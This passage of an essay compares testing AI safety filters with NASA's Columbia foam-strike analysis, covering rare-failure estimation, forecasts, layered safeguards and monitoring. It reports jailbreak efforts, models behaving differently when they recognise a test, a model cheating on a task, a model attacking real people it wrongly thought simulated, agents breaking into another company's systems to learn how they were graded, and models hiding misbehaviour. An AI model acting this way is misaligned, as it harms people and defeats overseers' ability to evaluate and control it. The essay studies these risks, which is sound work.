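Yang and colleagues have applied a related method to much rarer events. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the failure, with a penalty that keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original. This requires a signal that shows when the copy is getting closer to the failure, but no examples of the failure. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could estimate independently. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. For a typical event, estimates from 128 answers were off by no more than a factor of about 16 in 95 per cent of runs.

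This greatly extends the validated range, but only for small models and events that are easy to define. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Checking whether a token appears in an answer is also much simpler than judging whether the answer would help someone make a weapon.

Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of an altered one. Their method starts many answers, pauses at intervals, and shifts computation towards the ones that seem likely to end in failure. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each carry a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, sharing their combined weight of 0.02, and 50 of the others, sharing the remaining 0.98. If five of the 50 dangerous copies ended in harm and none of the others did, the estimated probability of harm would be 5 × 0.0004,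 or 0.002. Copying the wrong answers wastes computation but does not bias the estimate. The method uses the model's internal signals to choose which answers to copy, so it too requires access to the model's internals, and a trained evaluator still has to decide which finished answers are harmful.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, in which a program repeatedly edits an answer and accepts or rejects each edit. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

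These estimates all concern random variation in a model's answers to a fixed request, whereas an input filter faces variation in what people send. Researchers can apply importance sampling to inputs too, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest failures the method often finds no input that triggers them, and so estimates their probability as zero. The method also requires the exact probability of each input. A researcher can calculate this for randomly generated text, but a developer does not have it for real users' messages.

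### Forecasting from the worst cases

Another approach is to measure the risk of each request in a small test and extrapolate to a larger number of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. It starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Most requests in a test may have tiny probabilities, but the highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

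They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The researchers then fit a straight line to the ten highest test scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. They extend the line to predict the score of the worst request in a much larger set.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. A tenfold increase in requests has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If the line continues, the exponent for the worst request in 10,000 will be about −2.7, a probability of 0.2 per cent. For the worst in 100,000 it will be about −1.8, or 1.7 per cent, so a behaviour that looked negligible in the test would be easy to produce with the right request.

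Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A model wrote up to 100,000 requests on each subject. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the results for 10,000 or more, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

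| Forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 47 | 235 |
| Share of requests above a chosen risk | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer overall | 19 | 330 |

The forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. These results sound better than the typical error, a factor of 47, because the errors were very uneven. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Each line is fitted to only ten data points, so one unusual request can tilt it.

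The method underestimated the worst request's risk 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the bell curve. If a developer called it conservative for that reason, the label would, as with Crater, apply only to the range the researchers tested, in which the larger set was at most about a thousand times the size of the smaller one. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend that far, but they had no way to check, because checking would require generating the billion requests.

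Most of the experiments also used a stand-in for harm. The researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a statement of what a poison is made from, because that takes a single calculation, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

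Angell and colleagues aimed to remove the need for a stand-in by supplying better estimates for each request. They introduce their own forecast with extreme value theory, but the calculation doesn't extend any line. It uses the measured shares directly. If F is the share of test requests whose risk is no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is

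1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1 per cent of test requests are above the level, there is about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at least one of 300 new requests will be too. The researchers tried this on their 7,725 rewritten requests. They used 30 per cent of them to predict the riskiest of the rest, and judged the forecasts reliable.

That test was easy because they divided the rewrites at random. With 25 rewrites of each request, nearly every "unseen" one had other rewrites of the same request among those already measured. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst case in the test. If no test request exceeds the level, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new requests. Jones and colleagues' line allows for a worse case than any so far, but its errors are larger.

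Both forecasts assume that future requests will come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt their requests to the model or begin using it in new ways. They suggest repeating the forecast on real traffic after release, so that a developer would notice if the highest risks were growing faster than predicted.

### A guarantee, but in the less useful direction

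None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a given request. The bound is easy to misread, because the actual probability may be higher.

The calculation treats a model's possible answers as a branching tree in which every token is a fork with known probabilities. Suppose a model begins its answer with a certain word one time in 100 and follows it with a second word one time in 50, and that those two words are already harmful. Every answer that begins this way counts as harmful, so the total probability of harm is at least 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002. If a search finds another harmful branch with a probability of 0.00005, this lower bound rises to 0.00025. The tree is too large to search completely, but unexplored branches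 can only add to the total. The researchers use the model's internal signals to decide where to search first. If they choose poorly, the bound will be lower but still valid.

This lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous, but it can't prove that one is safe. In that respect it resembles the shot that broke panel 8, which showed that foam could break a panel without showing how often it would. Safety requires an upper bound, and for that Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method based on ordinary sampling. When n answers include no harmful ones, their 95 per cent interval has an upper limit of

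1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3.7/n, slightly more cautious than the rule of three. The table shows some of the results when the models sampled with their normal randomness from the ten most probable tokens at each step.

| Model and request | Certain lower bound | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for peaceful use | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
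| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% |

Phi-4's true probability of failure could be anywhere from one in 44 trillion to about one in four (26 per cent). The upper bound is so high because the researchers gave each method only 1,000 tokens. By the formula, 26 per cent corresponds to about a dozen answers without a failure. More computing would narrow the range, but lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about 3.7 million such answers, so the guarantee doesn't remove the limit that engineers described in 1993.

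The lower bound is calculated by arithmetic rather than fitted to data, so it is not limited to a validated range. It applies to one request, with fixed settings and a maximum length, and is valid only if the judge's decisions are correct. In the first three experiments in the table, the judge was a list of three words or phrases, and any answer containing one of them counted as harmful, so an answer that named a chemical only to warn against it would have counted.

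The calculation also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This is reasonable for a model alone but can fail for a model with an output filter. The filter may let through the first half of a dangerous reply and stop the second, so a tester would have to follow each branch until the reply ended or the filter stopped it.

### What the judge and the requests leave out

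The judge in these studies is sometimes a simple word list but usually a trained classifier, the same kind of program as a safety filter. If a developer uses such a judge to test a filter, and both fail to recognize instructions written in a home-made code, the test will record no failure. Sampling more answers won't help, because an altered model could produce thousands in that code and the judge would pass every one.

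If a judge missed a quarter of every kind of harmful answer, the estimate would be about a quarter too low, which is minor when the forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten. Missing every answer of one kind is more serious, because the average error could be the same but the estimate would leave out that kind completely. People can look for such gaps by reading a sample of the answers the judge passed, but they would need a very large sample if the missed kind is rare.

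Like benchmarks, these methods depend on which requests are chosen. They can greatly improve estimates of rare failures for requests similar to those in the set, but not for kinds of requests that the set leaves out.

A low probability of failure is also less reassuring when someone is trying to defeat the filter. A wording that ordinary users would send once in a billion messages poses little risk until an attacker finds and publishes it, after which anyone can send it. Developers can search for such wordings directly, but Jones and colleagues note that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in ordinary use and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but to estimate how often it will cause harm, a developer also has to predict what attackers will do.

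## Where does the comparison between a panel and a filter fail?

The most obvious difference is that people who want to misuse an AI model look for wordings that get past its filter, whereas the foam that came off Columbia's tank went wherever the air carried it. There are several other differences. Some of the differences make a filter safer than an RCC panel, and some make the filter's test results harder to trust.

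### An attacker looks for the weak spot

A large piece of foam was no more likely to hit a weak panel than a strong one, whereas attackers are more likely to use a particular kind of input if the filter fails to block it.

But a filter can fail on unfamiliar inputs even without an attacker. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 fixed rules meant to stop dangerous actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions overall. They missed 52.9 per cent in one collection, which covered cloud accounts, databases and other subjects the rules did not target, although nobody had adapted those actions to get past them. The rules were written by hand, unlike a trained filter, but they failed in the way the panel suggests, because a good overall score did not show how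 they would handle a kind of input they had not been tested on.

Defenders can also search for weak spots and measure the effort it takes to find them. In December 2025 the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past every system they tested. Nobody could measure a panel's resistance to foam in hours of effort, but for a filter that may be the most informative figure available, at least until attackers get better tools.

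### Known physics and an unknown boundary

Engineers learned a great deal from two shots at RCC panels because the same mechanics apply wherever the foam hits. James Walker could use the results to calculate what a lower strike or a different spin would have done. Blows of the same kind can also be ranked by severity, so if a panel survives a block of foam at 700 feet per second, an identical panel should survive the same block at 600, striking in the same place and at the same angle.

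Requests to an AI model can't be ranked by difficulty the way loads on a panel can be ranked by weight. A filter may block a blunt request and pass a polite one, or the reverse, and the developer has no theory for predicting which is harder for the filter to handle. Such a theory would be part of the understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby consider out of reach for systems that learn from examples.

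NASA needed measurements as well as the laws of mechanics, since before June 2003 most people in the programme trusted the panels to survive foam. Once it had a few measurements, NASA could use those laws to predict what would happen in cases nobody had tested. A developer who finds one jailbreak can usually guess at close variants, but has no comparable way to calculate where the next unrelated one will be.

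### Millions of tests, but a new filter each time

A filter is much easier to test than a panel. Investigators trusted the results of only one shot at each RCC panel, whereas a developer can run millions of texts through a filter without damaging it, and can retrain it within days if it performs badly.

Developers can also search old records on a scale that NASA could not. NASA had no pictures of the tank from 34 missions and no way to get them later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million for a model to review,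 and found no other incidents as serious. These were records of models at work, not trials of a filter, but they show how much evidence software leaves behind.

The fourth incident also shows that a large search can miss an incident. The first search covered 141,000 transcripts, but none that contained this incident, so examining those transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

Developers can retrain a filter quickly, but the retrained filter is a new component. The old test results apply only as far as it behaves like the previous version, and fixing one gap can open another. After every change, the developer has to repeat the old tests and think of new ones.

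A filter can be repaired quickly only after someone notices the fault. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier that it had missed for eleven months. After finding the gap, Anthropic judged one kind of chemical and biological risk to have been greater than it had thought, but still rated it no higher than "low".

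### When one miss is enough

A hole in one panel destroyed Columbia, but most single misses by a filter do little harm. The chatbot may produce an insult, or instructions that anyone could find in a library. A service that handles millions of harmful requests will let some through every day, and its developer can learn from them. Bloomfield and Rushby call this strategy "resilience", which means accepting some failures, recovering from them and adapting. They consider it well suited to new technologies, but not directly applicable where the harm is irreversible or very serious for society.

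The severity of a miss depends on what the filter protects. An agent can delete a company's live database or post a password in public with a single command. Yang gives both as reasons to check every action before it runs. Anthropic's 2026 risk assessment includes the threat of a model copying its own weights to computers outside the company's control, which nobody could reliably undo.

Biological weapons are a harder case. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it expected untrained people to need help with many steps, but a trained person might need help with only one. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had strong biological safeguards because trials of how much its models helped people with biology had produced concerning results, and because it had blocked potential attempts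 to use the models for bioweapons. A low average miss rate offers little reassurance against this kind of harm if the few misses include a request from someone who could use the answer to make a weapon.

Every copy of a filter also has the same weaknesses, so a method that defeats one copy will usually defeat all of them until the developer changes the filter. RCC panels, by contrast, varied from piece to piece, and the hole in Columbia's wing left the other orbiters undamaged.

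### Do two layers fail together?

Columbia had very little protection behind the panel. The insulation there could withstand only a small hole, so a foam strike that made a large one defeated both barriers at once. An AI service usually has more layers of protection: the model's training, an input filter, an output filter and sometimes a person who reviews suspicious cases.

How much a second layer helps depends on whether it catches what the first one misses:

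joint miss rate = first layer's miss rate × share of those misses that the second layer also misses

If two filters each miss 1 per cent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, the second misses 1 per cent of what the first lets through, and together they miss 100 harmful requests in a million. If the second instead misses 30 per cent of what the first lets through, together they miss 3,000 in a million. Each filter scores the same in both cases, so a developer who tested them separately could not tell which case applied.

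If safety techniques fail independently, the chance that they all fail together shrinks quickly as techniques are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of five independent techniques, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. The paper then examines whether real techniques share ways of failing.

Yang measured this for safeguards on agents' actions. The test ran the fixed rules and four AI judges (general-purpose language models asked to assess each action) on the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. The table shows two of the pairs.

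| Pair of layers | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

One judge missed about half of the dangerous actions that the other let through, which is worse than the 30 per cent in the invented example. The rules missed only about 12 per cent of those the judge let through, close to their miss rate on all the dangerous actions. The rules and the judge both missed just seven actions, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent, but even 2.6 per cent is well below the two judges' joint rate.

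Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers. When both layers have the same miss rate p, the formula is

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(p)

The two judges were equivalent to ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, independent layers, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent one would have. Across all the combinations, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules plus a judge to between 1.8 and 2.1.

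A layer's own score was a poor guide to what it would add. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, on a stricter count that included referrals to a person as misses. Yet the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had missed.

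The judges may overlap because they learned similar things, or because some actions are hard for anyone to assess. Yang could not separate these explanations. Difficulty accounted for between 32 and 62 per cent of the overlap, depending on the method. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the same input will fool layers built from one model family, and that layers can share a weakness in a particular language. If an input filter can't read Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter probably can't either. Buying filters from different companies may not solve this for long, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.

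Nobody was trying to defeat Yang's layers. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, leaving only the judges to catch it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a stack of seven safeguards and found that estimates of the stack's failure rate based on testing each safeguard separately were too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. Layering is still an advantage over Columbia's wing, because a second layer helps whenever it catches something the first misses. But the size of that advantage should be measured by testing the whole stack on the same inputs.

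### Recognizing a test

A panel responds to a tap the same way whether it comes from an inspector or a hailstone, but an AI model may respond differently if it identifies a situation as a test. In that case, a good test result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

According to cheema (2026), Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, and found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 per cent. The finding concerns the model, not a separate filter. The post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for not reporting how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

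Another LessWrong user tried to measure the effect on Claude Fable 5.2, released at the same time. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often the model cheated on a task that offered a tempting way to do so. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent (Fable 5.1). The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

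Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During a UK government security test in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In some situations it attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Believing that a situation is simulated can therefore make a model's behaviour worse as well as better.

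None of this shows that a small classifier, which reads a text and returns a score, behaves differently when tested. It can react to the style of a benchmark, but that is a fault in what it learned and doesn't require it to know it is being tested. The distinction is less clear when the safeguard is a large model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one leading AI agent monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning. Developers would have to check whether such a monitor puts in the same effort when it identifies a test as when it doesn't.

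### Strong safeguards or light loads?

A service can avoid disaster for years because its safeguards are strong, or because nothing has put much strain on them. On most of the shuttle's safe returns, the panels held up for the second reason.

An invented example shows how easily a model too limited to do much harm can be mistaken for an effective filter. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get dangerous help from a model, and the filter misses 5 per cent of them. If each of those 50 misses has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a disaster, the expected number of disasters is 0.05 a year, and there is about a 95 per cent chance of a year without one. If a more capable model raises the chance to one in 20, the expected number rises to 2.5 a year, although the filter's miss rate is the same.

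The same uncertainty affects reviews that assess the models themselves rather than filters. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that they might act on aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed, but based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or training. They relied entirely on Anthropic's own report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. In 2025 METR also agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, and cited "the limited capabilities of Opus 4" among its reasons.

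Anthropic's case also depends on not having seen certain kinds of misbehaviour. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the argument, says its most important claim is that models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour from the company's checks. If that claim is wrong, a clean record is much weaker evidence, just as a count of nicks in a panel could not include blows that left no mark. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might be better at concealment than the company believes, and that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

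The load on filters may already be growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much more access to private data, covered the danger from models that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Developers are better placed than NASA was in one respect, because they decide when to release a more capable model. They therefore know when the load on a filter is about to change and can test the filter again first.

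### Does safety engineering apply to AI at all?

The comparison assumes that engineering ideas such as loads, margins and validated ranges are useful for AI, which some people doubt. Safety engineers have mostly worked on machines with many parts that they could understand and test separately, and the main question was whether failures were rare enough under realistic conditions. An AI service may have few parts, and most of the danger may come from one that nobody understands. If that part can plan and act, a better comparison might be an organization guarding against a dishonest employee.

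This objection is stronger for an agent than for a filter, which has one narrow job and can usually only pass or block a text. A filter is therefore one of the more conventional components in an AI service, though it is no less opaque than the others.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that AI is opaque but draw a different conclusion. They contrast two approaches. Developers can try to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination, or they can trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by established methods. Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on the second approach but admit that many guards themselves need AI to detect what they are guarding against. A safety filter has this problem, since no simple program can judge whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon. Yang's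 rules work as a separate layer partly because computer commands have regular forms that a program can match.

They also agree that many serious accidents, including Challenger, came from unexpected interactions among parts and people rather than from one broken component. They still focus on components because current AI is unreliable enough to be a significant source of ordinary component failures. This fairly answers the complaint that comparing a panel with a filter leaves out the organization around each, but the answer would weaken if filters became very reliable.

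A similar dispute followed several incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Security specialists largely blamed a failure to take basic precautions, while AI safety researchers largely blamed a failure to give the agents the right aims. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between them in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They think known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research, not just "applying 30-year-old security methods to a new domain". They expect extra investment in control to do more good than extra investment in alignment, which puts them closer to Bloomfield and Rushby than to those who hope to make the model itself trustworthy.

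## What did NASA change, and what would the same changes mean for AI filters?

NASA flew the shuttle again on 26 July 2005, nearly 30 months after the loss of Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next launch. Four weeks before that launch, an independent panel, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), concluded that NASA had met 12 of the 15. The three unmet recommendations were the most direct defences against a repeat of the accident.

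| Change | What NASA did | The panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less debris from the tank | Removed the bipod ramps, improved hand-spraying of foam, added heaters to prevent ice | Not met: the tank could still shed dangerous pieces |
| Tougher orbiter | Made four changes, including more protection for the spar behind panels 5 to 13 | Not met: NASA dropped plans for stronger RCC because the shuttle was to retire by 2010 |
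| Repair in orbit | Developed methods for tiles and RCC | Not met: too immature to rely on |
| Inspection of RCC on the ground | Sent every panel back to the manufacturer, added infrared checks after flights | Met |
| Launch cameras | Added better cameras on the ground, on aircraft and on the shuttle itself | Met |
| Inspection in orbit | Put a laser scanner and cameras on a boom, arranged photographs from the space station | Met, though some damage could still escape notice |
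| Rescue | Planned for a stranded crew to shelter on the space station | Not a board recommendation, but NASA exceeded its own goal |

According to the Return to Flight Task Group, NASA would first try to remove the hazard, then rely on warning devices, and finally use special procedures in case the rest failed.

We can't tell from the later flights how well this worked. The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, and all landed safely. But if the risk had stayed at its earlier level of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. NASA's measurements on the ground and in flight are better evidence.

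### The ramp that NASA kept

NASA removed the foam ramp that had destroyed Columbia and worked out why foam kept coming off another part of the tank. The Return to Flight Task Group describes how nitrogen, which NASA used as a safety gas, condensed against the very cold hydrogen tank and seeped into small voids in the foam. During ascent the liquid turned back into gas and pushed the foam off. Workers rebuilt that section of foam with a method that left fewer voids.

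The tank also had two protuberance air load (PAL) ramps, long ridges of thick, hand-sprayed foam that shielded cables and pipes from the airflow. NASA knew that a PAL ramp could break off as large debris, and the ramps had lost foam on two early flights, STS-4 and STS-7. NASA kept them because it considered their flight history satisfactory, with no evidence of foam loss since a design change after STS-7. Workers did replace the first 10 feet of one 38-foot ramp, but mainly to reach the joint underneath.

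The same kind of reasoning had failed with the bipod ramp. Even if cameras had shown an intact PAL ramp on all 106 launches between STS-7 and the end of Columbia's last flight, by the rule of three, the loss rate could still have been as high as 2.8 per cent of flights. On about 30 per cent of all missions, the pictures could not show whether the bipod ramps were intact.

On STS-114, the first flight after the accident, a piece of a PAL ramp came off 127 seconds after launch. It was about three feet long and weighed about a pound, roughly 60 per cent as much as the block that broke panel 8 in the tests. Tank engineers had expected the largest debris to weigh about a tenth of a pound, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. The piece missed the orbiter, Discovery. NASA suspended shuttle flights the next day and did not launch another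 until July 2006.

NASA first suspected careless work at the factory. In December 2005, X-rays of another tank showed cracks caused by the foam expanding and contracting as the tank was filled and emptied. Wayne Hale, the manager who had tried to get pictures of Columbia, later apologized to the factory's workers.

The flight also showed that NASA had become better at assessing foam strikes. A smaller piece of foam apparently hit Discovery's right wing, and NASA estimated that it carried a tenth of the energy needed to do damage. The crew scanned the wing and found no damage. In 2003, NASA had not measured how much energy a strike needed to damage the wing, and the crew had no way to inspect the wing's leading edge from inside the orbiter.

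The closest AI equivalent to reducing the foam shed by the tank is making the model itself produce fewer harmful replies, so that less depends on the filter. Developers already do this. OpenAI, for example, credits better training for GPT-6 Astra's higher rate of refusing forbidden hacking requests. Some harmful replies will still reach the filter, just as the tank still shed some foam.

The PAL ramp also suggests that a developer who fixes one weakness should look for others with the same cause, including any that have not yet led to a known failure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did this with the bolt catchers, which stop a 65-pound bolt from flying loose when a booster separates. NASA had never properly tested them. When it did, it found that they could withstand only 0.956 times the expected load instead of the required 1.4 times, and it redesigned them.

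### Breaking plates to find the limit

To replace Crater and the ice equation, the board asked for computer models based on physics and checked against tests. Melis, Brand and colleagues (2007), in *Reinforced Carbon-Carbon Subcomponent Flat Plate Impact Testing for Space Shuttle Orbiter*, describe how NASA built them at three levels:

1. Researchers measured how RCC, foam and ice behave when something stretches or crushes them suddenly. Few such measurements existed.
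2. They fired foam and ice at flat RCC plates, 6 by 6 or 6 by 12 inches, in more than 100 tests.
3. They fired at full-size parts, including 15 shots at two copies of panel 9 and eight at a nose cap, to see whether the models still worked on real shapes.

The second level of testing provided damage thresholds, which the inspections never had. For each kind of projectile, at angles of 45 and 90 degrees, researchers looked for the highest speed that caused no detectable damage and the lowest speed that severely damaged both sides of the plate. They examined every plate with ultrasound and infrared imaging before and after the shot. High-speed cameras tracked dots painted on the back of the plate to measure how far it bent.

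Foam broke the plates by bending them, while ice tended to punch through. The plates also began to break internally before damage was visible on the surface. NASA therefore based its limits on the first damage that instruments could detect, which left a margin before a panel broke.

Engineers ran hundreds of simulations with the finished models to set limits for the wing and nose before STS-114. They also built a faster program for use during missions. *Wing Leading Edge RCC Rapid Response Damage Prediction Tool (IMPACT2)* reports that this program could simulate a foam impact in minutes, while the detailed program took hours. If foam hit a panel during a later mission, engineers would have an estimate based on foam and RCC within the day.

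The models still had gaps. The plates were new, whereas panels in service had lost some carbon. *Quasi-Static 3-Point Reinforced Carbon-Carbon Bend Test and Analysis* found that the detailed model predicted the average breaking load of RCC well, but its measure of damage was hard to match with the internal damage that instruments detected. The tank engineers had also met NASA's limits on debris, but NASA set those limits before it knew what impacts the orbiter could withstand, and they turned out to be too loose.

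NASA also improved its inspections. Engineers broke a third flown panel, which had made 27 flights, to measure how much strength it had lost. Together with the two panels tested earlier, the results supported the strength values NASA had been using. That makes severe hidden wear a less likely explanation for the loss of Columbia's panel, which was on its 28th flight, though one panel can't represent them all. The new inspections did not make RCC more resistant to impact. The Return to Flight Task Group stressed that they only compared it with its original manufacturing specification.

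**Testing a filter until it fails.** The equivalent for a filter is to attack it until an attack succeeds, then report how much effort that took. Anthropic pays attackers to do this, and the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI do it as outside testers. The evidence that it helps is encouraging but indirect. Anthropic's final design failed less often under attack than its 2025 design, but chance could explain part of the difference, and no one has compared two developers who differed only in how they tested.

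Developers could also look for the equivalent of damage that appears before a part breaks. A filter gives each text a score, so a harmful request that it blocks may still come close to getting through. Suppose the filter blocks any text that scores above 0.5, and a harmful request scores 0.95. If a tester rewords the request and the score falls to 0.55, the filter's pass rate on the test is unchanged, but the next rewording may get through. Recording how far each score is from the cutoff takes almost no extra work, because the filter already calculates the scores. It will not help when a text's score is far on the wrong side of the cutoff.

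**Stating the validated range.** Crater's users knew its limits and exceeded them because they had nothing better, but buyers of a filter often can't tell where its limits are. A useful statement might say that the filter was tested on 3,000 requests about chemical weapons, in English and Spanish, in plain text of up to 2,000 words, with no misses. A hospital planning to use the filter in Portuguese would then know that it needed a new test. FAR.AI comes close to this by listing the subjects and the threshold for success and stating that it used only fixed attacks. There is little direct evidence that such statements prevent harm, and a customer can ignore them.

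Publishing a filter's limits also creates a risk that NASA never faced. Publishing the limits of a shuttle panel does not change where foam goes, but a list of untested languages would help an attacker choose where to start. A developer could give the full list to customers and auditors and publish a shorter one. That would protect the filter from casual attackers but make outside criticism harder.

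### Sensors, cameras and false alarms

NASA mounted 132 accelerometers behind the leading edges of the wings to detect impacts. Yap, Macias and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Structural Health Monitoring of the Orbiter Wing Leading Edge* that, in ground tests, the system could register a strike like Columbia's. In flight it was almost too sensitive, with a typical launch producing up to 100 indications, mostly from small, harmless pieces of foam that engineers called popcorn.

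Analysts could not investigate every possible strike during a mission, and a list of 100 would not have helped managers decide anything. To shorten the list, engineers fired foam, ice and other debris at full-size wing sections and recorded the vibration. They set a threshold below which they were highly confident that an impact did no damage, and from the second flight after the accident, analysts reported only signals above it. A computer program also took over the first search through the data, after trials showed that it found everything an experienced analyst would have.

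The sensors helped on STS-132. A snagged cable kept the crew from pointing the laser scanner properly, so the early inspection could not rule out damage to the wing. Engineers concluded from the sensor readings and other pictures that launch debris was unlikely to have damaged the RCC. Managers continued the mission but waited for a later inspection before deciding on re-entry. Yap and colleagues also cite an unexpectedly large shower of foam on STS-127, six years after Columbia's loss, as a reason to keep the system.

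A developer can monitor a filter in the same way, by having a slower and more careful program examine a service's past conversations for harmful replies that got through. False alarms are a bigger problem here because misses are so rare. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, and the filter misses something harmful in 20 of them. A monitor that finds 90 per cent of the misses and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else gives reviewers

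20 × 0.9 = 18 real misses and 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

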